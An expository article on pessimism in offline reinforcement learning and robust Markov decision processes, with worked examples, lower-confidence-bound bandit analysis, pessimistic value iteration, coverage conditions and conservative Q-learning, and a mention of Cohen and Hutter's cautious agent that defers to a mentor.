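# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and robust Markov decision processes, and what it offers agents that defer for safety

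## What pessimism means for a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns from experience which actions earn reward. It follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. When the agent knows its environment only roughly, pessimism means choosing the policy with the highest value under an unfavourable but plausible estimate of that environment. Several groups of researchers came to use pessimism while working on different problems.

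Researchers in offline reinforcement learning want to learn a policy from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. Medicine and driving are the usual examples, because experimenting there is dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and that using a half-trained one is out of the question. Hospitals do, however, have records of how physicians treated past patients. Training in a simulator would also avoid experimenting on patients, but Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that an accurate simulator is hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, says that nobody should deploy a policy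 learned from hospital records without certifying, at a stated confidence, that it improves on current practice.

Work on robust Markov decision processes began with the problem of running a system well when its transition rates have been estimated with some error. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) constructed policies for the worst case within an error tolerance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, applied a similar calculation to a problem in AI safety. Designers can't list every bad outcome for an agent to avoid in a complex environment, so Cohen and Hutter looked for an agent that would avoid causing kinds of harm nobody had thought to specify.

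### A Markov decision process solved by hand

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The return is the total discounted reward over an episode or lifetime, and a policy's value is its expected return. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

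Take a machine with two states, running and broken. While it runs, the operator can drive it gently, for a reward of 1 per step and no risk, or hard, for a reward of 2 and a 5% chance per step of breaking it. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. Let γ be 0.9. The Bellman equation ties the value of each step to the value of the next:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

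Here V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′. Under the best policy, V(s′) is simply the largest Q-value on offer there.

The broken state is worth 0. Driving gently for ever is worth V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. Driving hard for ever is worth V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.95 × V, so V = 2/0.145, or about 13.8. Taking one gentle step first lowers this to 1 + 0.9 × 13.8, or about 13.4, so the best policy is always to drive hard.

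When there are thousands of states, a computer solves the equations by starting from a guess and applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, rather than by algebra. Starting from 0, the estimated value of hard driving rises to 2, then 3.71, then 5.17, and approaches 13.8. Jiang and Xie note that, for a fixed policy, each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

The result depends on that 5% breakdown rate, though. If the rate is p, hard driving is worth 2/(0.1 + 0.9p), which falls below 10 once p exceeds 1/9. At a rate of 20%, it is worth only 7.1.

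### Why the best-looking action tends to be overrated

A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate of every Q-value and moves each one towards a target. The target is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, and using the highest estimate causes trouble.

Suppose the machine had ten settings, each truly worth 10, and the agent's estimates had independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate would be right on average, but the highest of the ten would average about 10.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the excess as (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions, which is 1/3 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. The paper also shows that the errors need not be independent. If the errors in a state sum to zero but are not all zero,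 at least one is positive, so the highest estimate is too high. If their mean squared error is C, the excess is at least the square root of C/(m − 1).

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) states that, for plain random variables, the highest of several sample means overestimates the highest true mean on average. In reinforcement learning the error can also spread, because a state's overestimated value enters the targets for the states that lead to it. In practice the errors differ from state to state. If they were all equal, the ranking of actions would not change and, as van Hasselt and colleagues concede, no harm would follow.

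Double Q-learning, an earlier remedy for overestimation, keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to value it. Double DQN, its 2015 adaptation to neural networks, used a delayed copy of the same network as the second set and raised scores on several Atari games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that overestimation persists in Double DQN because the delayed copy remains correlated with the original. The paper's version trains two value functions. Across 57 Atari games, it beat Double DQN on 47 and reduced overestimation further.

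These repairs correct the estimated value of the winning action, but in a single choice they don't change which action wins. An agent with a fixed dataset also can't try the winner to check whether it is as good as estimated. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an extreme case with one state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The first action returns 1 on 99% of tries, and the dataset holds 10,000 tries of it. Every other action returns 1 on only 1% of tries, and the dataset holds one try of each. About ten of these bad actions will have a perfect average from their single try, while the good action will average about 0.99. An agent that picks the highest average therefore almost always picks a bad action, since the chance that no bad action has a perfect average is about 4 in 100,000.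 Ranking the actions by a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin for error, almost always finds the good one.

Buckman and colleagues admit that the example may look contrived, but they argue that choosing among 1,000 actions in one state resembles choosing among whole policies in an ordinary MDP, where the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Most of those policies are bad and most have little data behind them, so a policy chosen because it got lucky in the data is probably bad. The argument is plausible, but it is stronger in some settings than in others. They cite Atari experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which methods without pessimism did well on an extremely large and diverse dataset, but collapsed on smaller or less exploratory ones.

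They also prove a general inequality that explains why overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Let an agent choose the option with the highest estimated value. Its loss, compared with the truly best option, is at most the sum of two terms:

- the smallest total, over all options, of how far an option falls short of the best and how much the estimate underrates it;
- the largest amount by which the estimate overrates any option.

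The smallest total stays low if the estimate doesn't badly underrate at least one good policy, but keeping the largest overestimate low is much harder because no policy can be badly overrated. Pessimism reduces overestimation in exchange for more underestimation. Subtracting the same large amount from every policy's estimated value wouldn't change the ranking, so the deduction has to be larger where the agent knows less.

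### Lack of knowledge and chance

"Knows less" here refers to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Not knowing whether the breakdown rate is 5% or 20% is uncertainty of this kind. An operator who knew the rate exactly still couldn't tell whether the next hard step would break the machine, because that depends on chance in the environment, which no amount of data removes. In the example with 1,000 actions, every reward is a coin flip, but the dataset holds 10,000 flips of the good action's coin and only one flip of each of the others, so epistemic uncertainty is much lower for the good action.

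Suppose the operator's estimate of 5% comes from 20 logged hard steps with one breakdown. If the true rate were 20%, a log at least this good would still occur about 7% of the time, so 20% is not far-fetched. At that rate hard driving is worth 7.1, so a pessimistic operator who counts 20% as plausible drives gently and takes the certain 10. Now suppose the log holds 2,000 hard steps and 100 breakdowns. The estimate is still 5%, but a rate above 7% has become implausible, and even at 7% hard driving is worth 12.3. The operator now drives hard because they know the breakdown rate more precisely, even though the rate itself is the same.

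An agent can also be pessimistic about chance. Cohen and Hutter describe a method by Heger (1994) that maximises the worst-case return in an MDP whose probabilities are fully known. If the machine is driven hard, the worst case is a breakdown on the first step and a return of 2, and more data never improve that figure. Gaskett (2003) later found in experiments that this extreme form did more harm than good. A pessimistic agent, as the term is used here, averages over chance and takes the worst case only over what it doesn't know.

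The opposite of pessimism is optimism, which selects the policy with the highest best-case value. Optimism is a well-known way to explore, because it sends the agent towards the things it knows least about. Jiang and Xie describe optimism as leading the agent away from the data it has, and pessimism as keeping it close to them. Both are deliberate choices, unlike the maximisation error in Q-learning, which makes estimates too high without anyone intending it.

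### The calculation the methods share

The pessimistic choice fits in one line. Gather the plausible models of the environment into an uncertainty set U, and write V(π, M) for the value of policy π if model M were true. Then

choose the π that maximises [ the minimum over M in U of V(π, M) ]

The order matters because each candidate policy is evaluated in the model that is worst for it, and that model may differ between policies. If U contains every breakdown rate from 2% to 20%, gentle driving scores 10 in all of the models and hard driving scores 7.1 in its worst, so gentle driving is chosen. If U contains only the nominal model, the single best estimate, the calculation becomes ordinary planning and hard driving is chosen. When U contains the true environment, a policy's real value cannot be lower than its minimum over U. When the true environment lies outside U, a case known as misspecification,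 the real value can fall below that minimum.

Many offline algorithms never define a set of possible MDPs and simply subtract a penalty for uncertainty from their estimates. Buckman and colleagues state that their own uncertainty-penalised method is exactly equivalent to building a robust MDP from the data and solving it for the worst case. The two approaches are therefore formally the same for at least some offline algorithms.

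The methods differ in how they build U. An offline learner can count how often each action appears in the dataset and keep a narrower range of plausible models for actions that appear more often. Work on robust MDPs typically sets an error tolerance around estimated transition probabilities, often assuming rectangularity, which means that the worst case may be chosen separately for each state. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts from prior beliefs over a countable class of models, updates them on what it observes, and adds models to U, most probable first, until they cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. Cohen and Hutter object to the robust approach because a tolerance that holds uniformly over all states presupposes observations of all states, including the failures that a cautious agent is supposed never to visit.

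Robust MDPs were framed mainly around uncertain transitions, but an offline learner usually has to estimate rewards too, so U may need to let both vary. Uncertainty about rewards can reverse a decision by itself. If the reward for hard driving might be only 1.2 per step, its worst-case value at the 5% breakdown rate drops to about 8.3, and a pessimistic agent again chooses gentle driving, even if it is certain of the breakdown rate. Cohen and Hutter let both transitions and rewards vary. Their models predict observations and rewards together and may depend on the agent's whole history, so they need not satisfy the Markov property.

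Finally, agents differ in whether they have an alternative to acting. An offline learner or a robust controller has to choose an action in every state, so pessimism can only push it towards familiar actions. In Buckman and colleagues' account, a pessimistic learner imitates the behaviour in the dataset where other actions are uncertain and departs from it where the evidence allows. Cohen and Hutter's agent can instead let a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy, choose the action. They introduced the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. The operator with 20 hard steps on file drives gently, records no more hard steps, and so never learns that the rate is really 5%. A mentor who sometimes drives hard would supply the missing observations.

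## Lower confidence bounds when learning from a fixed dataset

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with one state and several actions, called arms, each with its own unknown average reward. Suppose that a dataset holds 400 samples of arm A, which average 0.70, and 4 samples of arm B, which average 0.90. The learner has to settle on one arm without trying either again. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse rules that raise or lower each average by a margin of up to

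√(2 log(k/δ) / n)

where n is the number of samples of that arm, k is the number of arms and δ is the chance of error that the learner accepts. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean. With k = 2 and δ = 0.1, the figures are:

| Arm | Samples | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
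| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | −0.32 | 2.12 |

A greedy learner compares the averages and chooses B. An optimist compares the upper bounds and also chooses B, while a pessimist compares the lower bounds and chooses A. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, B's lower bound of −0.32 means that four samples rule out almost nothing. B would need 58 samples with the same average before the pessimist preferred it.

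If every true mean lies within its arm's margin of that arm's average, the pessimist's loss, meaning its shortfall against the best arm, is at most twice the best arm's margin, however badly the data cover the other arms. The chosen arm is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best arm's lower bound because the pessimist picked the highest one. The best arm's lower bound is at most two margins below its true mean. If A is the best arm, the loss is at most about 0.25. If B is, the limit is 2.45, which is too large to be useful, but the same argument still guarantees that the pessimist's choice is at most about 0.25 worse than A. Xiao and colleagues trace the inequality to a theorem of Buckman and colleagues, but believe it was already folklore.

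### Pessimistic value iteration

Because overestimates spread from later steps to earlier ones, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a margin at every step. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, is for episodes of a fixed length H, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. It begins at the last step and works backwards. At step h it does the following:

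1. Estimate from the data, for each state and action, the immediate reward plus the value already computed for the next state.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a), which is larger where the data say less.
3. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps could bring.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and store that result as the state's value for use at step h − 1.

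The penalty Γ has to be what Jin and colleagues call an uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the estimate in item 1 is within Γ of the value that the true rewards and transitions would give, for all states, actions and steps at once. The learner sets ξ to a small number.

Take again the machine that can be driven gently or hard, with an estimated breakdown rate of 5% and a log that leaves any rate up to 20% plausible. A breakdown forfeits the whole value of the remaining steps, so a penalty of 0.15 times that value covers the possible error. (The rewards here are not scaled to between 0 and 1; scaling them would halve every figure.)

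| Steps left | Hard, estimated | Penalty | Hard, after penalty | Gentle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | hard |
| 2 | 3.90 | 0.30 | 3.60 | 3.00 | hard |
| 3 | 5.42 | 0.54 | 4.88 | 4.60 | hard |
| 4 | 6.64 | 0.73 | 5.90 | 5.88 | hard |
| 5 | 7.61 | 0.89 | 6.72 | 6.90 | gentle |

The penalty grows with the number of steps left because an earlier breakdown loses more reward. With five or more steps left, the penalty is large enough to make the operator drive gently, whereas an operator who subtracted nothing would drive hard in all five rows. A log long enough to rule out rates above 7% would raise this threshold from five steps to eleven, and knowing that the rate was exactly 5% would raise it to fifteen.

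With many states, the learner can't gather separate data on each one. Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear MDPs, in which expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of d features, φ(s, a). The estimate in item 1 is then a ridge regression, and the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) )

where the matrix Λ adds up the feature products φφᵀ over the dataset, plus the identity matrix, and β is a scale factor proportional to dH, apart from a logarithm. The penalty is small when the data contain many actions with similar features, even if this exact action never occurs. If every state and action has a feature of its own, the formula reduces to β/√(N + 1) for an action with N samples, which is close to the bandit margin.

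### Where the loss comes from

To explain why the penalty works, Jin and colleagues split the loss of any learned policy into three parts. For each state, action and step, let ι be the amount by which the learner's estimate is too low, compared with what the true rewards and transitions would give for the same next-step values. A negative ι is an overestimate. The loss is then exactly the sum of:

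- spurious correlation, which is the expected total of −ι along the path that the learned policy takes;
- intrinsic uncertainty, which is the expected total of ι along the path that the optimal policy takes;
- optimisation error, which is how much higher the learner's own estimates rate the optimal policy's actions than the learned policy's, totalled along the optimal path.

Suppose the true means are 0.70 for arm A and 0.50 for arm B. The greedy learner takes B and loses 0.20. It overestimated B by 0.40, so spurious correlation contributes 0.40. Its estimate of A was exact, so intrinsic uncertainty contributes nothing. It rated A 0.20 below B, so optimisation error contributes −0.20. The three terms sum to the loss of 0.20.

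Spurious correlation is the hard part to control. It is another case of the optimizer's curse, because the learned policy and the errors come from the same data. The optimal policy depends only on the environment, so the errors along its path are not selected for being large.

Now suppose that the penalties are valid. The estimate in item 1 is at most Γ too high, and subtracting Γ removes any excess, so no final estimate is too high and spurious correlation is zero or less. (Clipping does no harm, because the true figure lies in the same range.) Optimisation error is also zero or less, because the algorithm takes the highest-rated action in every state. That leaves intrinsic uncertainty. The original estimate may have been up to Γ too low, and the penalty lowers it by another Γ, so ι is at most 2Γ. Therefore

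loss ≤ 2 × the expected sum of Γ along the optimal policy's path

The bandit guarantee is the one-step case of this bound. The bound is loose in the machine example with five steps left and a true rate of 5%, where the right-hand side is about 4.7 and the pessimistic operator loses about 0.6 by driving gently once. It is more informative about how the loss shrinks with more data. In a linear MDP, if K logged episodes cover the optimal path well, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√K.

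Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case rate in linear MDPs, beyond factors of the dimension and the horizon. They assume very little about how the data came about. The logged actions can be arbitrary, and can even come from an adversary, as long as the rewards and next states come from the MDP in which the policy will run. (What happens when they don't is a separate problem.)

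### Covering one policy instead of all of them

The sum in the bound runs only over the optimal policy's path, so the dataset needs to cover only the states and actions on that path. Theorists measure how well the data covers a policy π by a concentrability coefficient, C(π). It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If the data distribution matches the two-arm dataset, C is 404/400 = 1.01 for the policy "take A" and 404/4 = 101 for "take B".

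Without pessimism, the standard error bounds grow with the highest C(π) among all candidate policies. To be useful, they therefore require all-policy coverage, which can be impossible to achieve. Jiang and Xie give the example of a decision tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, and no data distribution can keep C below a million for all of them. Pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, because its guarantee depends only on C for the policy the learner is compared with, which need not be optimal. If the data cover the optimal policy badly but a decent one well, a pessimistic learner is still guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the decent one.

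In a bandit, such a guarantee can be obtained by computing an error bound for each policy π from C(π) and subtracting it from the policy's estimated value. This doesn't work in an MDP, where C(π) is unknown because it depends on where π leads, and so on the unknown transitions. Pessimistic value iteration avoids the problem by penalising individual states and actions, so that C(π) appears only in the proof. Jiang and Xie describe another method, which keeps every candidate value function that fits the data within statistical error and scores each policy by the lowest value that any of them assigns to it.

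In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use C*, the value of C for the optimal policy, as a scale connecting imitation learning to offline reinforcement learning. At C* = 1, an expert produced all the data, and the learner can simply copy the expert. As C* rises, more of the dataset consists of states and actions that the optimal policy would never visit, and the learner has to use the rewards to tell good behaviour from bad. In practice, C* is unknown, so they ask whether a single lower-confidence-bound rule can do well across the whole scale, and find that the answer depends on the type of problem.

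In a bandit with N samples, the rule's expected loss is at most of order √(C*/N), up to logarithms, and when C* is 2 or more no method has a better worst case. When C* is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data distribution, and imitation, which takes the most frequent arm, does far better than the rule. At C* = 1.5 and N = 1,000, the bound for imitation is below 10⁻²⁵. Once C* exceeds 2, imitation fails completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no setting of the penalty gets the best rate both above and below C* = 2. With a very large penalty the rule takes the most frequent arm, and with a very small one it takes the arm with the highest average.

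A contextual bandit has several states but no transitions between them, as when each patient arrives with different symptoms and gets one treatment. Here pessimism does adapt to C*. With S states, the loss is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate for every C*. For near-expert data the first term vanishes, so the loss shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. With 10,000 samples, those rates are 1/10,000 and 1/100. Copying the most frequent action in each state no longer works unless the data are purely expert, because a bad action may be the most common in some states even when good actions are more common overall.

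For full MDPs, the rule gets the 1/N rate when C* is within about 1/N of 1, and a rate of √(C*/N) otherwise (leaving out factors for the number of states and the horizon). Their upper and lower bounds don't match for intermediate values of C*, where a significant part of the data, but not nearly all of it, comes from the optimal policy. They conjecture that the rule is optimal there too, but confirm this only in a three-step example. The general case is hard because errors in the next state's value can outweigh a clear difference in sample counts.

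### Are optimists any worse?

These results might suggest that pessimism is simply the correct way to use a fixed dataset. Xiao and colleagues dispute this for bandits. They consider every rule that ranks arms by

average + α/√n

with α anywhere from −β to β, where β = √(2 log(k/δ)). The lowest α gives the pessimist, zero gives the greedy rule and the highest gives the optimist. With the sample counts fixed in advance, they prove that each of these rules has a worst-case loss of at most 12 √(log(k/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the count of the least-sampled arm. They also prove that every algorithm whatsoever has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times 1/√n_min. So optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules are all minimax optimal, meaning that their worst case is the best achievable, up to a logarithmic factor. In the two-arm example, B's four samples decide the worst case. B may be excellent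 or terrible, and a rule that always guards against one possibility is exposed to the other.

This result is compatible with that of Rashidinejad and colleagues, who show that taking the highest average can fail badly. For any loss below 0.3 and any N of at least 500, they find a two-armed bandit in which the greedy rule loses at least that much on average, while pessimism loses only about 1/√N. The two papers differ because they take the worst case over different things. Rashidinejad and colleagues let the counts be random, so a bad arm can be rare enough to turn up only a few times even in a very large dataset. They also limit C*, which guarantees that the best arm is reasonably common. Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and let any arm be the best, including the one with four samples. The case for pessimism therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the data cover a good policy.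 If the best arm is among the rare ones, the pessimist's guarantee is weak and the optimist may do better.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can match, on every individual problem, the best that any minimax-optimal rule could do there, even up to a constant factor. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two arms each, where arm 1 is better in the first problem and arm 2 is better in the second. A rule biased towards arm 1 does extremely well on the first problem and relatively badly on the second, while a rule biased towards arm 2 does the reverse. No single rule can match both biased rules, and the ratio between a rule's loss and the best achievable loss grows without limit as data accumulate.

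That theorem is about ratios, and the errors themselves can be very rare. With 100 samples of each arm, the two arms in the proof differ in mean by 1, and the neutral rule picks the wrong one in fewer than one in a trillion datasets. A biased rule errs even more rarely on the problem that suits it. The choice of rule matters in practice mainly when some arm has few samples, because then even the minimax limit allows a large loss.

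Xiao and colleagues give two arguments for pessimism. The first is that optimism wins in fewer circumstances. Suppose m of the k arms appear many times in the logs and the others once each. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm is well sampled, whereas the optimistic rule needs every bad arm to be well sampled, so that none can still look promising. If the m arms are chosen at random, the upper bound on loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is only 1/2 for two arms, but 251/252 for ten arms of which five are well sampled. Because the calculation compares bounds rather than the losses themselves, they checked it by simulating up to 10,000 bandits for each k. The share in which the pessimistic rule did best of the three quickly approached 1 as k grew. With two arms, optimism and pessimism each won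 half the time.

Doctors and machine operators, though, mostly choose actions they believe to be good, so a random selection of arms is not a realistic model of their logs. Their choices should favour the pessimist more than random selection does, although a log of one incompetent operator could favour the optimist. In the paper's simulations with 100 arms, pessimism won when the logging policy preferred the best or the tenth-best arm, and optimism won when the policy rarely chose the good arms. Even then, an optimist with a fixed dataset can't correct a bad choice later, as it could if it were exploring.

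In their other argument, Xiao and colleagues divide the loss on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best arm's value there, for an estimator that already knows which arm is best. By this weighted measure, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a factor of about √(log n), where n is the total number of samples, while on some datasets the optimistic and greedy rules do worse by an unlimited factor. This result makes precise the inequality of twice the best arm's margin. It won't persuade someone who cares most about problems in which the best arm is poorly documented, because the weighting discounts large losses in those problems. Xiao and colleagues present the result as showing that pessimism helps when the dataset is informative about the best arm's value.

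### Limits when the state space is large

In large problems, the learner can't keep a separate estimate for each state, so it picks from a class F of candidate value functions, such as those a certain neural network can represent. Learning can fail even if F contains the true value function, a condition called realizability that would be enough in most of machine learning. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that fitting each estimate to targets computed from the previous one can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimisation and a realizable one-parameter class.

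The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the Bellman equation to any function in F gives another function in F. Enlarging F can break this assumption, because the requirement then applies to each added function too. Pessimistic value iteration needs an even stronger assumption. Subtracting a penalty may take an estimate out of F, so the Bellman equation has to map every possible function into F, and with linear functions this holds only if the environment is a linear MDP. The algorithm also needs a valid error margin at each individual state and action, which is available for linear regression but hard to obtain for neural networks. A common shortcut is to treat the last layer of the network as the features φ, but Jiang and Xie point out that this loses the guarantee.

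Scoring a policy by the lowest value function that fits the data avoids pointwise margins and, in the linear case, requires less coverage. The data have to cover only the average feature vector along the comparison policy's path, whereas pessimistic value iteration requires coverage of every feature direction the policy visits. But finding the lowest value function is a nested optimisation problem, which is hard to solve reliably with neural networks.

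Many practical methods estimate only Q*, the Q-values of the optimal policy, rather than a value function for each candidate policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that for these methods realizability, Bellman completeness and coverage of the optimal policy are not sufficient even together. In its construction, the learner first chooses between two actions, one of which has a higher average reward by a small amount Δ. The higher-reward action leads through one of many intermediate states to a safe side, where an action that appears in the data gives a reward of 1. The other leads through similar states to a risky side, where the action in the data gives a reward of 0. The risky side also has two actions that never appear in the data, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −2.

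Perfect play earns 1 on either side, so the correct Q* is the same for all the intermediate states and doesn't show which side they lead to. The learner can find the better first action by comparing rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or by waiting until the same intermediate state appears in two records, which takes about √|S| samples, where |S| is the number of states. Until it has enough samples for one of these, it can only guess, which lowers its reward by about 1/2 on average. In an ordinary bandit, a learner that confuses two actions that differ by Δ loses only Δ. The class F has just four functions here, so the difficulty is choosing a safe policy from the few candidates that remain rather than narrowing down Q*.

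Liu and colleagues also find that researchers have used "pessimism" to mean two different calculations. The first chooses the policy with the best worst case. The second finds the plausible Q* under which the best policy earns least, and acts optimally for that Q*. Suppose there are two actions, x and y, and two plausible sets of values. In the first set, x is worth 1 and y is worth 0. In the second, x is worth 0.49 and y is worth 0.51. The first calculation chooses x, which never earns less than 0.49. The second calculation chooses y, because the best action earns only 0.51 in the second set and y is the best action there. If the first set is true, y earns 1 less than x, whereas x never earns more than 0.02 less than y. Methods that estimate only Q* tend to use the second, riskier calculation because a set of plausible Q* functions doesn't directly give the value of an arbitrary policy.

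Liu and colleagues instead propose judging a policy by its shortfall against the best policy in each plausible model, giving less weight to models whose best policy the data support poorly, and letting the learner randomise. Jiang and Xie point out that keeping the worst-case shortfall small is a different goal from keeping the worst-case return high. In the two-arm example, with rewards between 0 and 1, always taking A risks a shortfall of 0.42, which occurs if A is worth 0.58 and B is worth 1. Taking A about two-thirds of the time and B otherwise reduces the largest expected shortfall to 0.28, but it also lowers the guaranteed return.

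Liu and colleagues bound their method's loss by the sum of a decision term, which reflects the difficulty of choosing among the remaining candidates, and an estimation term. Three conditions control the decision term, including a clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state, and a regulariser that keeps the policy near a reference policy. Another three control the estimation term. Learning is feasible under any of the nine combinations, seven of which they count as new. In the regularised case, the number of samples needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε², where an earlier analysis had 1/ε⁴, so halving the loss takes four times the data instead of sixteen. They also use these techniques to analyse Conservative Q-learning, a widely used penalty method for neural networks, and describe this as the first analysis of it to go beyond small tables of states.

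## Conservative Q-learning and other penalties for neural networks

A margin that shrinks with the sample count is useful only if state-action pairs recur in the data. A simulated robot's state is a list of joint angles and speeds, and its action is a list of motor forces. These quantities are continuous, so hardly any state-action pair occurs twice in a log, and almost every action a new policy might take has a count of zero. A count-based margin would therefore treat an action that differs from a logged one in the fifth decimal place the same as an action unlike anything in the data.

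A neural network produces a Q-value for every action, because all states and actions share its parameters. But the logged rewards only test its estimates at logged actions. For other actions, the estimate depends on how the network generalises, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that networks tend to be overconfident there. The regression penalty for linear MDPs replaces counts with similarity between features, but it needs fixed features, and a network's features change as it trains.

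In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out that a policy trained on such estimates drifts towards overrated actions for which the log has no data to correct the estimates. The Bellman targets only use states from the log, so unfamiliar states become a problem only once the policy runs. Kumar and colleagues changed the loss that trains the network instead of trying to measure how uncertain each estimate is, and called the result conservative Q-learning, or CQL.

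### The loss, term by term

Let π be the policy under evaluation and π_b the policy that produced the data. At each update, CQL looks for the Q that minimises

α × [average of Q(s, a) with a from π] − α × [average of Q(s, a) with a from π_b] + ½ × [average of (Q(s, a) − y)² over the data]

All three terms use states from the dataset. The target y is the logged reward plus γ times the current estimate of the next state's value under π. The first term pushes down the Q-values of actions that π favours, where an overestimate does the most harm. The second pushes up the Q-values of actions in the data, and the third fits Q to the Bellman target y. The coefficient α sets the weight of the first two terms relative to the third.

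In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, calculus gives the minimum exactly. The slope of the loss at action a is α(π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)) from the two pushes and π_b(a|s)(Q(s, a) − y) from the fit. They cancel when

Q(s, a) = y − α( π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1 )

Suppose there are two actions, the policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the data contain them equally often. One update then shifts the Q-values as follows:

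| | π | π_b | Shift under CQL | Shift without the push up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8α | −1.8α |
| Second action | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.8α | −0.2α |
| Average under π | | | −0.64α | −1.64α |

The policy's average value falls by 0.64α, while the second action's Q-value rises by 0.8α, so the lower bound holds for the policy's average value but not for every action. Leaving out the push up gives a lower bound for every action, but it lowers the policy's average value by a further α. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the push up must use the data policy, because with any other distribution, some policy's average value is too high.

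The average fall can't be negative, because it equals α times the sum of (π − π_b)²/π_b over the actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson χ² divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when π matches the data policy π_b.

These shifts apply to a single update, and they accumulate when the same choice recurs. If it recurs at every step and γ is 0.9, the policy's value falls by 0.64α/0.1 = 6.4α. The second action's estimate is then 4.96α too low, because the discounted drop in future value, 0.9 × 6.4α = 5.76α, exceeds the action's bonus of 0.8α. Overestimates of single actions remain mainly near the end of an episode, or where later states are penalized little. Even so, a designer who wanted to veto one dangerous action based on its Q-value couldn't rely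 on CQL's estimate being low enough.

### What the theorem requires

For a fixed policy π, Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimate of its value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value at every state in the dataset. They assume that:

- the Q-values form a table, and each update finds the exact minimum;
- the first term pushes down actions drawn from π itself;
- the data policy gives every action a positive probability at every state in the dataset;
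- the logged rewards and transitions are close to the true ones, within a margin proportional to 1/√n;
- α exceeds a threshold, which is proportional to the largest 1/√n over the states, divided by the χ² divergence.

The third assumption excludes actions that never occur in the log, which cause most of the problems. When Q-values are stored in a table, the squared error has no term for such an action, so lowering its Q-value always lowers the loss, which therefore has no minimum.

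The threshold for α falls as the data grow, so whoever runs CQL has to lower α to match. In the earlier log, with 400 samples of arm A and 4 of arm B, a policy that always takes B has a ratio π/π_b of 101, so CQL lowers B's estimated value by 100α. With a hundred times as many samples of each arm, the ratio and the penalty would stay the same, whereas the Hoeffding margin would shrink by a factor of ten. In their Atari experiments, Kumar and colleagues set α to 4 with 1% of the data and to 1 with 10%. They also sketch a version that divides the penalty by the count, but it can be used only where counts are available.

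The threshold also grows without limit as π approaches the data policy. For π = (0.51, 0.49) in the two-action example, the divergence is 0.0004 instead of 0.64, so α has to be 1,600 times as large. CQL deducts nothing from a policy that copies the data, even though sampling error can also make the estimate for that policy too high.

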